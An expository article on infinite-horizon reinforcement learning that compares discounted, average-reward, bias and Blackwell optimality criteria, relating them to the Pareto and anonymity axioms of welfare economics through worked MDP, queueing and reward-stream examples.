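# Blackwell optimality and average-reward criteria in infinite-horizon reinforcement learning

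## Markov decision processes, reward streams and the axioms of Pareto and anonymity

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts repeatedly, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. If the task has a last step, the designers can add up the rewards and prefer the behaviour with the larger expected total. Many tasks, such as restocking a warehouse or routing telephone traffic, have no natural last step. Over an endless future, the total reward is usually infinite however the agent behaves, so the designers need another rule for comparing endless sequences of rewards.

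Several rules can rank infinite reward streams. Discounting is the most popular in reinforcement learning, according to Dewanto and Gallagher's *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021). It gives later rewards less weight, so that the total stays finite. The average-reward criterion compares only the long-run reward per step. Blackwell optimality, named after the statistician David Blackwell, requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. On many problems these rules pick the same policy. Where they differ, two conditions from welfare economics, Pareto and anonymity, help show what each rule gives up.

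### A two-state example

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state-action pair, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. At each time t = 1, 2, 3, ... the agent observes the state, chooses an action, collects the reward and moves to the next state. The classical theory assumes finitely many states and actions.

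*Optimality Conditions & Classification of Average Cost MDPs*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, gives an example with two states, called "low" and "high" here. In the low state the reward is 1, and the process moves to high with probability 0.2. In the high state the reward is 2, and the process moves to low with probability 0.4. Otherwise it stays where it is. (The lecture treats these numbers as costs, but the arithmetic is the same for rewards.) The lecture's example has only one action in each state, so suppose the low state also offers a second. The original action is "collect", and the new one is "climb", which gives no reward and always moves the process to high.

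A policy is a rule for choosing actions at all future times. A stationary policy chooses each action from the current state alone. In the example, only the low state offers a choice, so the two stationary policies are to always collect there or to always climb. A policy that collects on odd steps and climbs on even ones is not stationary.

Once the policy and the starting state are fixed, so is the stream of expected rewards u = (u1, u2, ...). Start in low and always collect. The first reward is 1. At time 2 the process is low with probability 0.8 and high with probability 0.2, so u2 = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The next two entries are 1.28 and 1.312, and in general

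u_t = 4/3 − (1/3) × 0.4^(t−1),

which climbs towards 4/3. Always climbing yields 0, 2, 1.2, 1.52 and so on, alternately below and above 10/7, where it settles.

The reward of 1.2 in this process is the expected value of a reward that is either 1 or 2, so anyone who ranks policies by such streams assumes risk neutrality. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (Jonsson, 2022) makes this assumption explicit. In its framework, a sure reward of 2 ranks below an even chance of 1 or 4, because the gamble's expected value is 2.5. A risk-averse agent might well choose the sure 2, but the framework cannot represent that choice.

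### Totals that are infinite or undefined

After n steps, the expected total reward is approximately 4n/3 − 5/9 for collecting and 10n/7 − 50/49 for climbing. Climbing gains about 0.095 per step on collecting, but both totals grow without limit, so comparing the infinite totals can't rank climbing higher.

A total can also fail to exist without being infinite. For example, the running totals of the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ... alternate between 1 and 0. Kallenberg notes in *Finite State and Action MDPs* that the undiscounted total may be infinite or may not exist. Oscillating series are common here because comparing two streams means subtracting one from the other, and the difference of two repeating streams often oscillates. Subtracting (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) from (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) gives the terms of the series above.

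Mathematicians have two classical ways of giving it a value. Cesàro summation averages the running totals. For 1, 0, 1, 0, ... the average of the first n is 1/2 when n is even and slightly more when n is odd, and the excess dies away, so the Cesàro sum is 1/2. Abel summation shrinks the terms by powers of a number γ below 1, adds them up, and then lets γ rise to 1. Here

1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + ... = 1/(1 + γ),

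which is 0.526 at γ = 0.9, 0.5025 at γ = 0.99, and 1/2 in the limit.

Frobenius proved in 1880 that a series with a Cesàro sum has an equal Abel sum. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) uses a more general version for series where neither limit need exist, in which the lower and upper Abel limits always lie between the lower and upper Cesàro limits. These methods enter the theory of MDPs because Abel summation is discounting, with γ as the discount factor.

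### Four criteria

The discounted criterion fixes γ and ranks streams by

V_γ(u) = u1 + γu2 + γ²u3 + ...

A reward one step later counts γ times as much. Bounded rewards and γ below 1 make the sum finite.

The average-reward criterion ranks streams by their gain,

g(u) = the limit, as n grows, of (u1 + ... + un)/n.

This limit always exists for a stationary policy in a finite MDP. For other policies it may not, and then one has to choose between the lower and upper limits.

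The bias measures what the gain leaves out. It is the sum

h(u) = (u1 − g) + (u2 − g) + (u3 − g) + ...,

with Cesàro summation where the plain sum oscillates. Under "always collect" the bias is −5/9 from the low state and 10/9 from the high state. The two starting points have the same gain, 4/3, but a start in high is worth 5/3 more in all. Bias optimality means having the largest bias among the policies that have the largest gain. The 1970 paper *Computing a Bias-Optimal Policy in a Discrete-Time Markov Decision Problem* describes this as more selective than maximising the gain, and breaks the computation into three simpler decision problems in sequence.

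Blackwell optimality returns to discounting but refuses to settle on one γ. A policy π is Blackwell optimal if there is some threshold below 1 such that

V_γ(π) ≥ V_γ(π′) for every policy π′, every starting state and every γ above the threshold.

A Blackwell-optimal policy exists in every finite MDP. The IISc lecture motivates the definition with a practical problem. One policy might be optimal at a discount factor of 0.99 and another at 0.9999, so it is unclear how close to 1 the factor needs to be.

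In the example, under "always collect", being in high instead of low is worth 1/(1 − 0.4γ), because the gap in expected reward starts at 1 and shrinks to 0.4 of its size with each step. Climbing gives up a reward of 1 now and raises the probability of being in high at the next step from 0.2 to 1, which is worth 0.8γ/(1 − 0.4γ). This gain equals the lost reward at γ = 5/6. Collecting is better below that threshold and climbing is better above it, so "always climb" is Blackwell optimal.

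| From the low state | Always collect | Always climb |
|---|---|---|
| First four expected rewards | 1, 1.2, 1.28, 1.312 | 0, 2, 1.2, 1.52 |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.67 |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.9 | 12.81 | 13.24 |
| Gain | 1.33 | 1.43 |
| Bias | −0.56 | −1.02 |

Collecting has the larger bias here, but it is not bias optimal because its gain is smaller and bias is compared only between policies with equal gain.

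A single formula, which goes back to Blackwell's work, ties the four criteria together. For a stationary policy,

V_γ = g/(1 − γ) + h + e(γ),

where e(γ) goes to 0 as γ rises to 1. For "always collect" from low at γ = 0.99, the first two terms give 133.33 − 0.56, or 132.78, and the exact value agrees to two decimal places. When two policies differ in gain, the first term grows without bound and eventually swamps everything else. When they have the same gain, that term cancels and the bias decides. If the biases match as well, only e(γ) is left. A difference there disappears in the limit, but it can have the same sign for every γ short of 1, and Blackwell optimality takes it into account.

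The last two criteria can also be defined directly on streams, regardless of the policy that produced them. In the limit-discounted order, u is at least as good as v if the lower limit of V_γ(u − v) as γ rises to 1 is at least 0. In the Blackwell order, u is at least as good as v if V_γ(u − v) is at least 0 for every γ above some threshold.

### Names for the same criterion

Bias optimality, as most recent authors call it, has at least three other names, which Jonsson (2017) clarifies in a footnote to *On Permutations and Equity Among Generations*. Blackwell called it "near optimality", Lippman (1969) used "1-optimality" in *Criterion Equivalence in Discrete Dynamic Programming*, and later authors prefer "0-discount optimality".

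That last name belongs to a numbered family that the operations researcher Arthur Veinott introduced. A policy π is n-discount optimal if, against every other policy π′ and from every starting state, the lower limit of

(V_γ(π) − V_γ(π′))/(1 − γ)^n

is not negative as γ rises to 1. With n = −1 this is the average-reward criterion, and with n = 0 it is bias optimality. So Lippman's 1-optimality is 0-discount optimality. It is not 1-discount optimality, which is a stricter test. Suppose that one policy trails another by exactly 1 − γ in discounted value. The shortfall vanishes in the limit, so the policy passes at n = 0, but dividing by 1 − γ leaves −1 and it fails at n = 1. Larger n means a finer test, and Kallenberg reports that in an MDP with N states the family reaches Blackwell optimality by n = N − 1.

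The 2017 paper is presented as giving an axiomatic basis for Blackwell optimality and marks its main relation with a B, but the formula for that relation defines the limit-discounted order, which corresponds to 1-optimality.

### Pareto, anonymity and completeness

Each criterion defines a relation "at least as good as" between streams. Economists who study such relations usually require only that they be reflexive (every stream is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if u is at least as good as v, and v is at least as good as w, then u is at least as good as w). Further conditions are axioms that one may accept or reject.

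Under strong Pareto, a reward stream u is strictly better than v if u_t ≥ v_t at every time t and u_t > v_t at some time. Adding one unit of reward at a single step therefore makes a stream strictly better.

Under anonymity, reward streams u and v are equally good if u results from v by swapping the rewards at two times. Repeating the swap extends this to any rearrangement of finitely many rewards. Extending it to rearrangements that move infinitely many rewards requires a stronger axiom, strong anonymity.

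Discounting at a fixed γ between 0 and 1 satisfies Strong Pareto because every time step has positive weight. It violates anonymity because swapping the first two rewards can change a stream's value. The stream (1, 0, 0, ...) has value 1 and (0, 1, 0, 0, ...) has value γ, so at γ = 0.9 the swap lowers the value by a tenth.

Completeness requires that for any two streams, at least one is at least as good as the other. A stationary policy in a finite MDP produces a stream that is the sum of an eventually repeating part and a remainder that shrinks exponentially, like the constant 4/3 and the powers of 0.4 above. Jonsson proved that the limit-discounted order ranks every pair of such streams. But no explicit rule can satisfy completeness, Strong Pareto and anonymity on the set of all bounded streams.

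### One agent or many generations

In reinforcement learning, the entries u_t of a stream are the rewards that one agent receives at successive steps. Welfare economics uses the same kind of stream to describe a society that never ends, with u_t as the utility of generation t.

For a single agent, anonymity rules out pure time preference, so a unit of reward at step 500 is worth as much as a unit at step 5. It still allows discounting for some other reasons. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish environments where discounting is part of the problem from those where the designer adds it. If an outside event ends the process with probability 1 − γ at each step, the expected undiscounted total up to the ending equals the discounted value. The discount factor is then a property of the environment, and the expected reward at step 500 is small because the process will probably have ended by then. Someone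 who accepts anonymity can include that risk in the expected rewards and then weight all steps equally.

Applied to generations, anonymity means that swapping the welfare of two generations leaves society's prospects equally good, so nobody counts for less by being born later. This version carries more moral weight than the single-agent version, but it also assumes that different people's utilities measure welfare on a common scale. Without that assumption, swapping them makes no sense. The single-agent version meets this requirement almost automatically, because an agent's designers set one scale of reward for all steps. An engineer can therefore accept anonymity for generations and still reject it as a modelling choice for a machine.

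Strong Pareto carries over more easily. It rules out indifference to an extra reward for the agent, or to a benefit for one generation that leaves the others no worse off.

### From Ramsey to Blackwell and Veinott

The objection to discounting is older than MDPs. Jonsson and Voorneveld trace it at least to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick and the economist Arthur Pigou. Its best-known statement is in Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), on how much of its income a nation should save. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination", though he also worked out the discounted case later in the paper.

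Ramsey did not discount, so he faced an infinite total. He instead summed the shortfall from Bliss, the highest rate of enjoyment that the community can reach or approach, over all time and looked for the savings plan that minimized this sum. The sum is finite for a plan that approaches Bliss fast enough and infinite for any plan that stays a fixed distance below it. The bias of a policy rests on much the same idea, with the policy's gain in place of Bliss. But each policy has its own gain, whereas Bliss is the same for all plans, so biases are comparable only between policies with equal gains.

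Gaspard (2009) writes in *Ramsey's theory of National Saving* that Ramsey's paper was forgotten for about thirty-five years. Meanwhile, the theory of MDPs developed from other work. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on MDPs, credit Richard Bellman with the systematic study of dynamic programming and report that many experts see Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on stochastic games as the first study of MDPs. Ronald Howard's 1960 book examined the average reward.

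Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, treated the undiscounted problem, which Howard had also studied, as the limit of discounted problems. In 1966 Veinott proposed a criterion, usually called average overtaking, that replaces Blackwell's discounting with Cesàro averages of the running reward totals. Veinott conjectured that stationary policies could be optimal under this criterion, and Denardo and Miller (1968), in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*, confirmed this for finite MDPs. In 1969 Lippman showed that in finite MDPs a policy is 1-optimal exactly when it is average overtaking optimal, so the Abel (discounted) and Cesàro criteria select the same policies. The equivalence can fail in infinite models, and Flynn (1976), in *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming*, studied the case of countably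 many states.

Meanwhile, welfare economists were developing their own theory of infinite streams. In 1960, Tjalling Koopmans gave discounting an axiomatic basis and formally defined impatience. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker in 1965 and David Gale in 1967 proposed undiscounted criteria that compare running totals over longer and longer horizons. Much later work examined which rankings satisfy both Strong Pareto and anonymity. In 2018, Jonsson and Voorneveld proposed "limit-discounted utilitarianism" as a new criterion for welfare across generations. It has the same formula as the limit-discounted order, which underlies the 1-optimality that Lippman had named in 1969.

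## A one-time reward that the long-run average ignores

Strong Pareto ranks the reward stream (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) above (0, 0, 0, 0, ...). The average of the first stream's first n rewards is 1/n, which tends to 0, and the second stream's average is always 0. The average-reward criterion therefore ranks the two as equally good, which violates Strong Pareto.

Making a one-time reward larger does not change the long-run average reward, or gain. In *Bias Optimality*, Lewis and Puterman describe an agent with two actions in its first state, one with a reward of 100 and the other with a reward of 1. Both actions lead to a second state, where the agent receives 1 at every later step. The gain is 1 for either action, although nobody would knowingly choose the smaller reward. According to Jonsson, the standard criticism of the average is that it does not reflect improvements in any finite number of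 periods.

### Which improvements count

Two reward streams can also have the same long-run average when one is better at every step. The stream (1, 1/2, 1/4, ...) is better than the zero stream throughout, but its rewards sum to only 2, so the average of the first n is less than 2/n, which tends to 0. A finite MDP can produce this stream in expectation. Suppose the starting state offers "work", which gives a reward of 1 and then ends the job with probability 1/2, and "quit", which gives no reward and ends the job at once. All rewards are 0 after the job ends. Always working gives expected rewards of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and quitting gives the zero stream. The average therefore fails even weak Pareto, which requires a strict preference only when one stream is better at every step.

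The improvements that the average ignores can even have an infinite total. For example, a stream could have a reward of 1 at times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 at all other times. The first million steps contain 20 of these rewards, an average of 0.00002, and in the limit the average is 0. A stationary policy in a finite MDP can't produce this stream, because its expected rewards settle into a repeating cycle. If one stationary policy yields at least as much expected reward as another at every time and both have the same gain, their cycles must coincide. The difference between their expected rewards then shrinks exponentially, so the total improvement is finite.

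Improvements that recur regularly do raise the gain. An extra 0.01 at every step raises it by 0.01, and an extra 0.01 at every tenth step raises it by 0.001. Nakamura (2025), in *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams*, gives the name Uniform Pareto to the requirement that a stream is strictly better if it is better by at least some fixed amount at every time. Li and Wakker (2024), in *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams*, show that the average satisfies Strong Pareto among streams that repeat exactly, because any improvement returns in every cycle. They also note that weak Pareto holds if any two outcomes of different value differ by at least some fixed amount. This helps less in an MDP than one might expect, because expected rewards can come arbitrarily close to 0 even when the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, as in the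 job above.

### The gain and its optimality equations

The gain of a stationary policy is the average of the rewards in the different states, each weighted by the long-run fraction of time that the process spends in that state (Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues, 2020, *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning*). Under "always collect" in the earlier two-state example, the process spends 2/3 of the time in the low state, where the reward is 1, and 1/3 in the high state, where the reward is 2, so the gain is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3. A state that the process visits only once has weight 0, however large its reward.

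Marinacci (1998), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance*, gives an example of a stream with no average. It has 2 ones, 4 zeros, 8 ones, 16 zeros and so on, and its running average keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. For such streams theorists use lower limits, in one of two ways. The usual rule gives each stream the lower limit of its own average. This stream scores 1/3 and loses to a constant reward of 0.4. Jonsson instead subtracts the streams first, so that u is at least as good as v if

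the lower limit, as n grows, of [(u1 − v1) + ... + (un − vn)]/n is at least 0.

Under this definition, neither the swinging stream nor the constant 0.4 is at least as good as the other, because the average difference keeps changing sign. The usual rule can rank every pair, but it isn't additive. Swapping the ones and zeros in the swinging stream gives a new stream that also scores 1/3. An even chance of getting either stream has an expected reward of 1/2 at every step, so it scores 1/2, whereas an additive rule would give it 1/3.

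To find a policy with the largest gain, one solves an optimality equation. When the largest gain is the same from every starting state, the equation is

g + h(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) },

with one line for each state s. Here r(s, a) is the reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, and the sum runs over all s′. The unknowns are the gain g and a number h(s) for each state, which measures the advantage of being there. In the two-state example the solution has g = 10/7, and h is 10/7 higher in the high state than in the low state. With h set to 0 in the low state, climbing from there is worth 10/7 and collecting is worth 1 + 0.2 × 10/7 = 9/7, so climbing attains the maximum.

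Any policy that attains the maximum in the average-reward optimality equation in every state has the largest gain, but other policies can have it too. In Lewis and Puterman's example, only the action with a reward of 100 attains the maximum, so solving the equation gives the sensible answer even though the average-reward criterion ranks the actions equally. This doesn't always happen, because actions can also tie in the equation.

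The single equation is enough in two common classes of model. In a unichain model, every stationary policy leads to a single set of recurring states, so its gain does not depend on the starting state. In a communicating model, the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, so the best gain is the same from every state, though a bad policy's gain may still depend on the start. For example, if there are two rooms and the actions are "stay" and "move", an agent that always stays keeps earning the reward of its first room, but an agent that starts in the worse room can move to the better one. The best gain is also the same from every state in a weakly communicating model, which adds some states that every policy eventually leaves for good.

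In a general multichain model the best gain can depend on the starting state, because some choices are irreversible. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, mention a robot that goes down a steep slope and cannot climb back. The gain is then a function g(s), and the theory needs two nested equations:

g(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′),

g(s) + h(s) = max over a in A*(s) of { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) },

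where A*(s) contains only the actions that attain the maximum in the first equation. Suppose going left pays 10 once and then 1 per step for ever, while going right pays nothing at first and then 2 per step for ever. The first equation compares gains of 1 and 2 and keeps only "right". Without it, one could set h to 0 in both final states, compare 10 with 0 in the second equation, and go left. If the best gain is the same everywhere, the first equation holds for every action and rules nothing out.

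### Finite swaps and infinite rearrangements

Swapping the rewards at times 5 and 500 leaves every running total from time 500 onwards unchanged, so the long-run average stays the same. The average therefore satisfies anonymity, but not strong anonymity. The stream (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) has average 1/2 and contains infinitely many 1s and 0s. Taking the 1s and 0s in their original order, but placing two 0s after each 1, gives the stream (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...). This stream uses every original reward exactly once, but its average is 1/3. Other rearrangements can give any average from 0 to 1.

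Marinacci considers this sensitivity desirable because an agent indifferent to all rearrangements could not distinguish a high payoff at every second step from the same payoff at every fourth step. Marinacci proves that such indifference, called strong anonymity, combined with several other axioms, leaves only one criterion, the lower limit of the rewards themselves. Under that criterion, (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is no better than a stream of zeros. Strong anonymity also conflicts with Strong Pareto.

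Many infinite rearrangements do leave the average unchanged. Reordering rewards within successive blocks of a fixed length never changes it. For instance, exchanging neighbours turns (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) into (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), and both average 1/2, though the first has the higher bias. Marinacci's patience axiom covers rearrangements that leave the long-run frequency of rewards at or above each level unchanged. If a bounded stream has such frequencies, these rearrangements also preserve its average, because the frequencies determine it.

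### Axioms that lead to the average

One reason to accept a criterion that ignores a one-time reward is an impossibility result that Peter Diamond published in 1965. As Nakamura recounts, no complete and continuous ranking satisfies both Pareto and anonymity. Criteria based on running totals satisfy Pareto but lack completeness or continuity. Nakamura keeps completeness and continuity, and weakens Pareto to Uniform Pareto.

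Nakamura proves that, on bounded streams that have an average, only the average satisfies Uniform Pareto, anonymity, continuity, one-generation additivity and mean consistency. One-generation additivity requires that adding the same amount to both streams at one time leaves their ranking unchanged. Mean consistency requires that u be at least as good as v if it is at least as good for every sufficiently large T when each stream's values after time T are replaced by its own average up to T.

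Three of these axioms are enough to make a one-time reward worthless:

1. Compare (1, 0, 0, ...) with (1/2, 1/2, 0, ...). Adding 1/2 at time 2 to both gives (1, 1/2, 0, ...) and (1/2, 1, 0, ...), which differ by a swap. By anonymity and additivity, the original streams are equally good.
2. Repeating this argument spreads the reward further, so (1, 0, 0, ...) is as good as n rewards of 1/n followed by zeros.
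3. As n grows, that stream comes within 1/n of zero at every time. By continuity, (1, 0, 0, ...) is as good as (0, 0, 0, ...).

Nakamura describes the weakening of Pareto as slight. That seems an understatement, since the weakened axiom allows indifference to rewards at times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, even though their total is infinite. The third step is the disputable one. It measures the distance between two streams by their largest difference at any one time. Jonsson's axiomatisation of average overtaking gives an example of a distance that instead adds up the differences and caps the sum at 1. Under that distance, n rewards of 1/n stay at distance 1 from the zero stream however large n is, so the argument fails. Nakamura's choice does have a practical advantage. If every reward is wrong by up to 0.001, the average is wrong by at most 0.001, but the error in the total can grow without limit.

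Marinacci's derivation of the average criterion contradicts Strong Pareto more directly. Its time invariance axiom requires that dropping any finite number of rewards from the start of a stream leaves it equally good. Dropping the first reward of (1, 0, 0, ...) leaves the zero stream, so the axiom ranks the two equally, while Strong Pareto ranks (1, 0, 0, ...) higher. The derivation keeps only monotonicity, the weaker condition that a stream at least as good at every time is not worse. Marinacci argues that any criterion meant as a limit of discounting must satisfy time invariance. This is true of the limit of (1 − γ)V_γ, which equals the gain whenever the average exists, but only because the factor 1 − γ shrinks the one-time reward to zero. Without that factor, the value of (1, 0, 0, ...) exceeds that of the zero stream by exactly 1 at every discount factor, and the limit-discounted order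 ranks it higher.

With a technical condition, Marinacci's axioms yield a new criterion, the Pólya index, rather than the usual lower-limit rule for streams without an average. The index averages only the last small fraction of a long horizon, and it equals the ordinary average wherever that exists. For the stream whose running average swings between 1/3 and 2/3, the index is 0 because that last fraction can fall entirely within a run of zeros. Marinacci could not identify a further axiom that would single out the lower limit.

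The average of a finite sequence does not ignore a one-time reward, since an extra reward of 1 in a sequence of length n raises the average by 1/n. In *Average Utility Maximization*, Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2014) give necessary and sufficient conditions for ranking sequences of varying length by average utility. The ranking must be complete and transitive. It must not depend on the order of the entries, and entries shared by two sequences of equal length must not affect how the two compare. Repeating a whole sequence must leave it equally good, and a small advantage repeated often enough must outweigh any fixed disadvantage.

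Li and Wakker extend these conditions to streams that repeat forever, and then evaluate all other streams by comparing them with repeating ones. They don't assume continuity, but another axiom has a similar effect. It allows a strict preference between two streams only if two repeating streams, one better than the other, fit between them on all sufficiently long forecasts. No repeating stream better than zero fits below (1, 0, 0, ...), because repeating the first n entries of (1, 0, 0, ...) gives an average of only 1/n. Li and Wakker say that Strong Pareto need not hold beyond the repeating streams, depending on which other streams the domain contains.

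*A Characterization of Cesàro Average Utility* (Pivato, 2020) works with continuous utility. Its axioms include indifference to a large family of infinite rearrangements and a form of separability, under which times where two streams agree do not affect their ranking. Li and Wakker note that the resulting criterion fails Strong Pareto. *Planning for the long run* (Khan and Stinchcombe, 2018) bases preferences on "first order distributional overtaking". These preferences treat present and future equally and satisfy the Pareto criterion "modulo null sets", which exempts improvements confined to a negligible set of times.

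### Ties in a warehouse and in a queue

Ignoring early rewards matters in practice when several policies share the largest gain. Lewis and Puterman imagine a warehouse manager who reorders when stock falls below a level s and restocks to a level S. Several pairs (s, S) may achieve the lowest long-run average cost. The manager could follow any ordering policy for any finite time, then switch to one of these pairs, and still achieve it. Lewis and Puterman suggest choosing the policy with the largest bias.

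*Bias Optimality in Controlled Queueing Systems* concerns a single-server queue with random arrivals and service times, where a controller may turn customers away. The gain-optimal stationary policies that satisfy the optimality equation are control-limit policies, which admit a customer only while fewer than L are present. At most two values of L can tie for the largest gain, and they are always consecutive. The policy with the larger L is the unique bias-optimal stationary policy, and it is also Blackwell optimal.

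In a small discrete-time version, a counter has room for three customers. At each step, either a customer arrives or the current service ends, with equal probability. If the counter is empty, the second outcome changes nothing. Admitting a customer gives a reward of 6, and each customer present at the start of a step gives a reward of −1.

With a limit of 1, the counter is empty half the time and holds one customer the other half. The expected rewards in these states are 3 and −1, so the gain is 1. With a limit of 2, the process spends a third of its time with each of 0, 1 and 2 customers, where the expected rewards are 3, 2 and −2, so the gain is again 1. A limit of 3 gives a gain of only 0.75. The optimality equation doesn't distinguish between limits of 1 and 2, because its solution h is 6 lower with two customers than with one, which cancels the payment of 6 for admitting the second.

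From an empty counter, the expected rewards are

- limit 1: 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, ...
- limit 2: 3, 2.5, 1.5, 1.375, 1.125, ...

The second stream falls towards 1 but stays above it, so the larger limit is better at every step after the first. Strong Pareto alone would settle the choice, and the average is indifferent. The bias favours the larger limit from every start:

| Customers at the start | Bias, limit 1 | Bias, limit 2 |
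|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4.67 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | −8 | −5.33 |

Finding the bias-optimal policy requires a third optimality equation. In effect, it treats −h as a reward and maximises its long-run average over the actions that tied in the second equation. If h is 0 for an empty counter, −h is 0, 4 and 10 with 0, 1 and 2 customers. The average of −h is 2 under the smaller limit and 14/3 under the larger, and these averages are the two policies' biases from an empty counter.

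When the system starts with one customer, the Pareto criterion does not rank the two limits, because the larger one yields more at the first step and less at the second. The larger limit yields 2, 0.5, 1.25, 0.875 and so on, while the smaller yields −1, 1, 1, 1 and so on. The differences sum to 8/3 over all steps, so the larger limit's bias is higher by that amount.

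## A repeating reward stream delayed by one step

In the queueing example, the differences between the two reward streams had a finite sum, which determined the better choice. When rewards repeat in a cycle, the differences can repeat too, and then they have no ordinary sum.

Jonsson gives an example with three states and no randomness, a variation on one from Denardo and Miller. In the first state the agent has two actions. One pays 2 and leads to the second state, and the other pays a fixed number c and leads to the third. After that the agent's actions make no difference. The process alternates between the second state, which pays 0, and the third, which pays 2. The two actions give the streams

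u = (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...),

v = (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...).

The second stream is the first one delayed by a step, with c as the reward in the gap. The agent has to decide how large c must be to make up for the delay. The average-reward criterion can't determine this, because both streams average 1 whatever c is. Under that criterion, the first action is optimal even if c is a million.

### Running totals that keep changing sign

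The cumulative sum of u − v is 2 − c after an odd number of steps and −c after an even number. With c = 0.5, an agent that took the first action is 1.5 ahead after one step, 0.5 behind after two, 1.5 ahead after three, and so on forever.

The overtaking criterion ranks u at least as good as v if the lower limit of this running total is non-negative. The lower limit is −c, so u ranks at least as good as v only when c is 0 or less. Similarly, v ranks at least as good as u only when c is 2 or more. For any c strictly between 0 and 2, neither stream is at least as good as the other, and no policy is overtaking optimal. Economists usually call this rule the catching-up criterion and reserve "overtaking" for von Weizsäcker's version, in which the running total must be non-negative at every time from some point on. That version also fails to rank the two streams when c is strictly between 0 and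 2.

One way around the problem is to use a weaker criterion, under which a policy is optimal if no other policy is strictly better. Both actions are then optimal for every c between 0 and 2. Jonsson notes that studies of economic growth have often used this weaker form. Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan (2016) proved that deterministic MDPs have stationary policies that satisfy a related criterion, sporadic overtaking optimality, and gave examples with random transitions where no policy does. Schochetman and Smith, in *Optimality criteria for deterministic discrete-time infinite horizon optimization*, look for a criterion that is neither overselective (no policy is optimal) nor underselective (most policies are). In this example, overtaking is overselective, while its weaker form and the average-reward criterion are underselective.

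Overtaking leaves u and v unranked for c between 0 and 2 only because the cycle in this example is exact. Suppose that the process fails to switch states with probability 0.01 at each step after the first. The two streams still have the same average, but the expected differences from the second step on are now −2, 1.96, −1.9208 and so on, shrinking in size by 2% each step. They sum to about −1.01, so the running total settles at about 0.99 − c. Overtaking then ranks u higher when c is below about 0.99 and v higher when c is above it. This threshold approaches 1 as the failure probability goes to 0, although there is no threshold between 0 and 2 when the probability is exactly 0.

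### Three calculations that give the same threshold

The discounted value of u is 2/(1 − γ²), and the discounted value of v is c plus γ times that amount. The difference is

V_γ(u − v) = 2/(1 + γ) − c.

At γ = 0.5 the first action is better as long as c is below 1.33. The threshold falls to 1.053 at γ = 0.9 and to 1.005 at γ = 0.99. As γ rises to 1 the difference tends to 1 − c, so the limit-discounted order ranks u higher when c is below 1, v higher when c is above 1, and the two as equally good at c = 1. (The Blackwell order has no tie at c = 1, because 2/(1 + γ) is greater than 1 for every γ below 1.)

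Comparing the biases gives the same answer. Subtracting the gain of 1 from each reward in u leaves 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., which has Cesàro sum 1/2. The same subtraction in v leaves c − 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., which has Cesàro sum c − 1/2. The bias of u therefore exceeds the bias of v by 1 − c.

Veinott's average overtaking criterion averages the first n running totals of u − v and ranks u at least as good as v if the lower limit of these averages, as n grows, is not negative. Here the running totals alternate between 2 − c and −c. Their average is 1 − c when n is even and 1 − c + 1/n when n is odd, so the limit is again 1 − c. The average of the first n totals is the expected lead of u over v if the process stops at a time drawn at random from the first n steps.

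| c | Average reward | Overtaking | Discounting at γ = 0.5 | Limit-discounted, bias and average overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | tie | u | u | u |
| 0.5 | tie | no ranking | u | u |
| 1 | tie | no ranking | u | tie |
| 1.2 | tie | no ranking | u | v |
| 2 | tie | v | v | v |

Lippman's equivalence between 1-optimality and average overtaking optimality extends the agreement in the last column to every finite MDP. A formula in Jonsson and Voorneveld's proof of their inequalities for Abel and Cesàro limits shows why the two criteria are so close. Write C_n for the average of the first n running totals of u − v. Then

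V_γ(u − v) = (1 − γ)² × (C_1 + 2γC_2 + 3γ²C_3 + ...).

The weights (1 − γ)², 2γ(1 − γ)², 3γ²(1 − γ)² and so on add up to 1, so the discounted difference is a weighted average of the C_n. As γ rises to 1, the weight on any fixed number of early terms vanishes, so if the C_n converge, the discounted difference converges to the same limit. In a finite MDP, the C_n converge whenever two stationary policies have equal gains. In infinite models, they may keep oscillating. An average overtaking optimal policy is still 1-optimal there, but a 1-optimal policy need not be average overtaking optimal.

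### How the criterion satisfies both Pareto and anonymity

In a finite MDP, the limit-discounted order ranks stationary policies by gain, then by bias if the gains are equal. It satisfies both Strong Pareto, which the average-reward criterion violates, and anonymity, which discounting with a fixed factor violates.

Suppose u is at least as good as v at every time and better at some time. Then every term of V_γ(u − v) is non-negative, at least one is positive, and none shrinks as γ rises. The limit is therefore positive or infinite, so u is strictly better. For anonymity, suppose v is u with the rewards at times s and t swapped, and those two rewards differ by x. The discounted values differ by x(γ^(s−1) − γ^(t−1)) or its negative. This difference is not 0 at a fixed γ but tends to 0 as γ rises to 1, so the streams are equally good.

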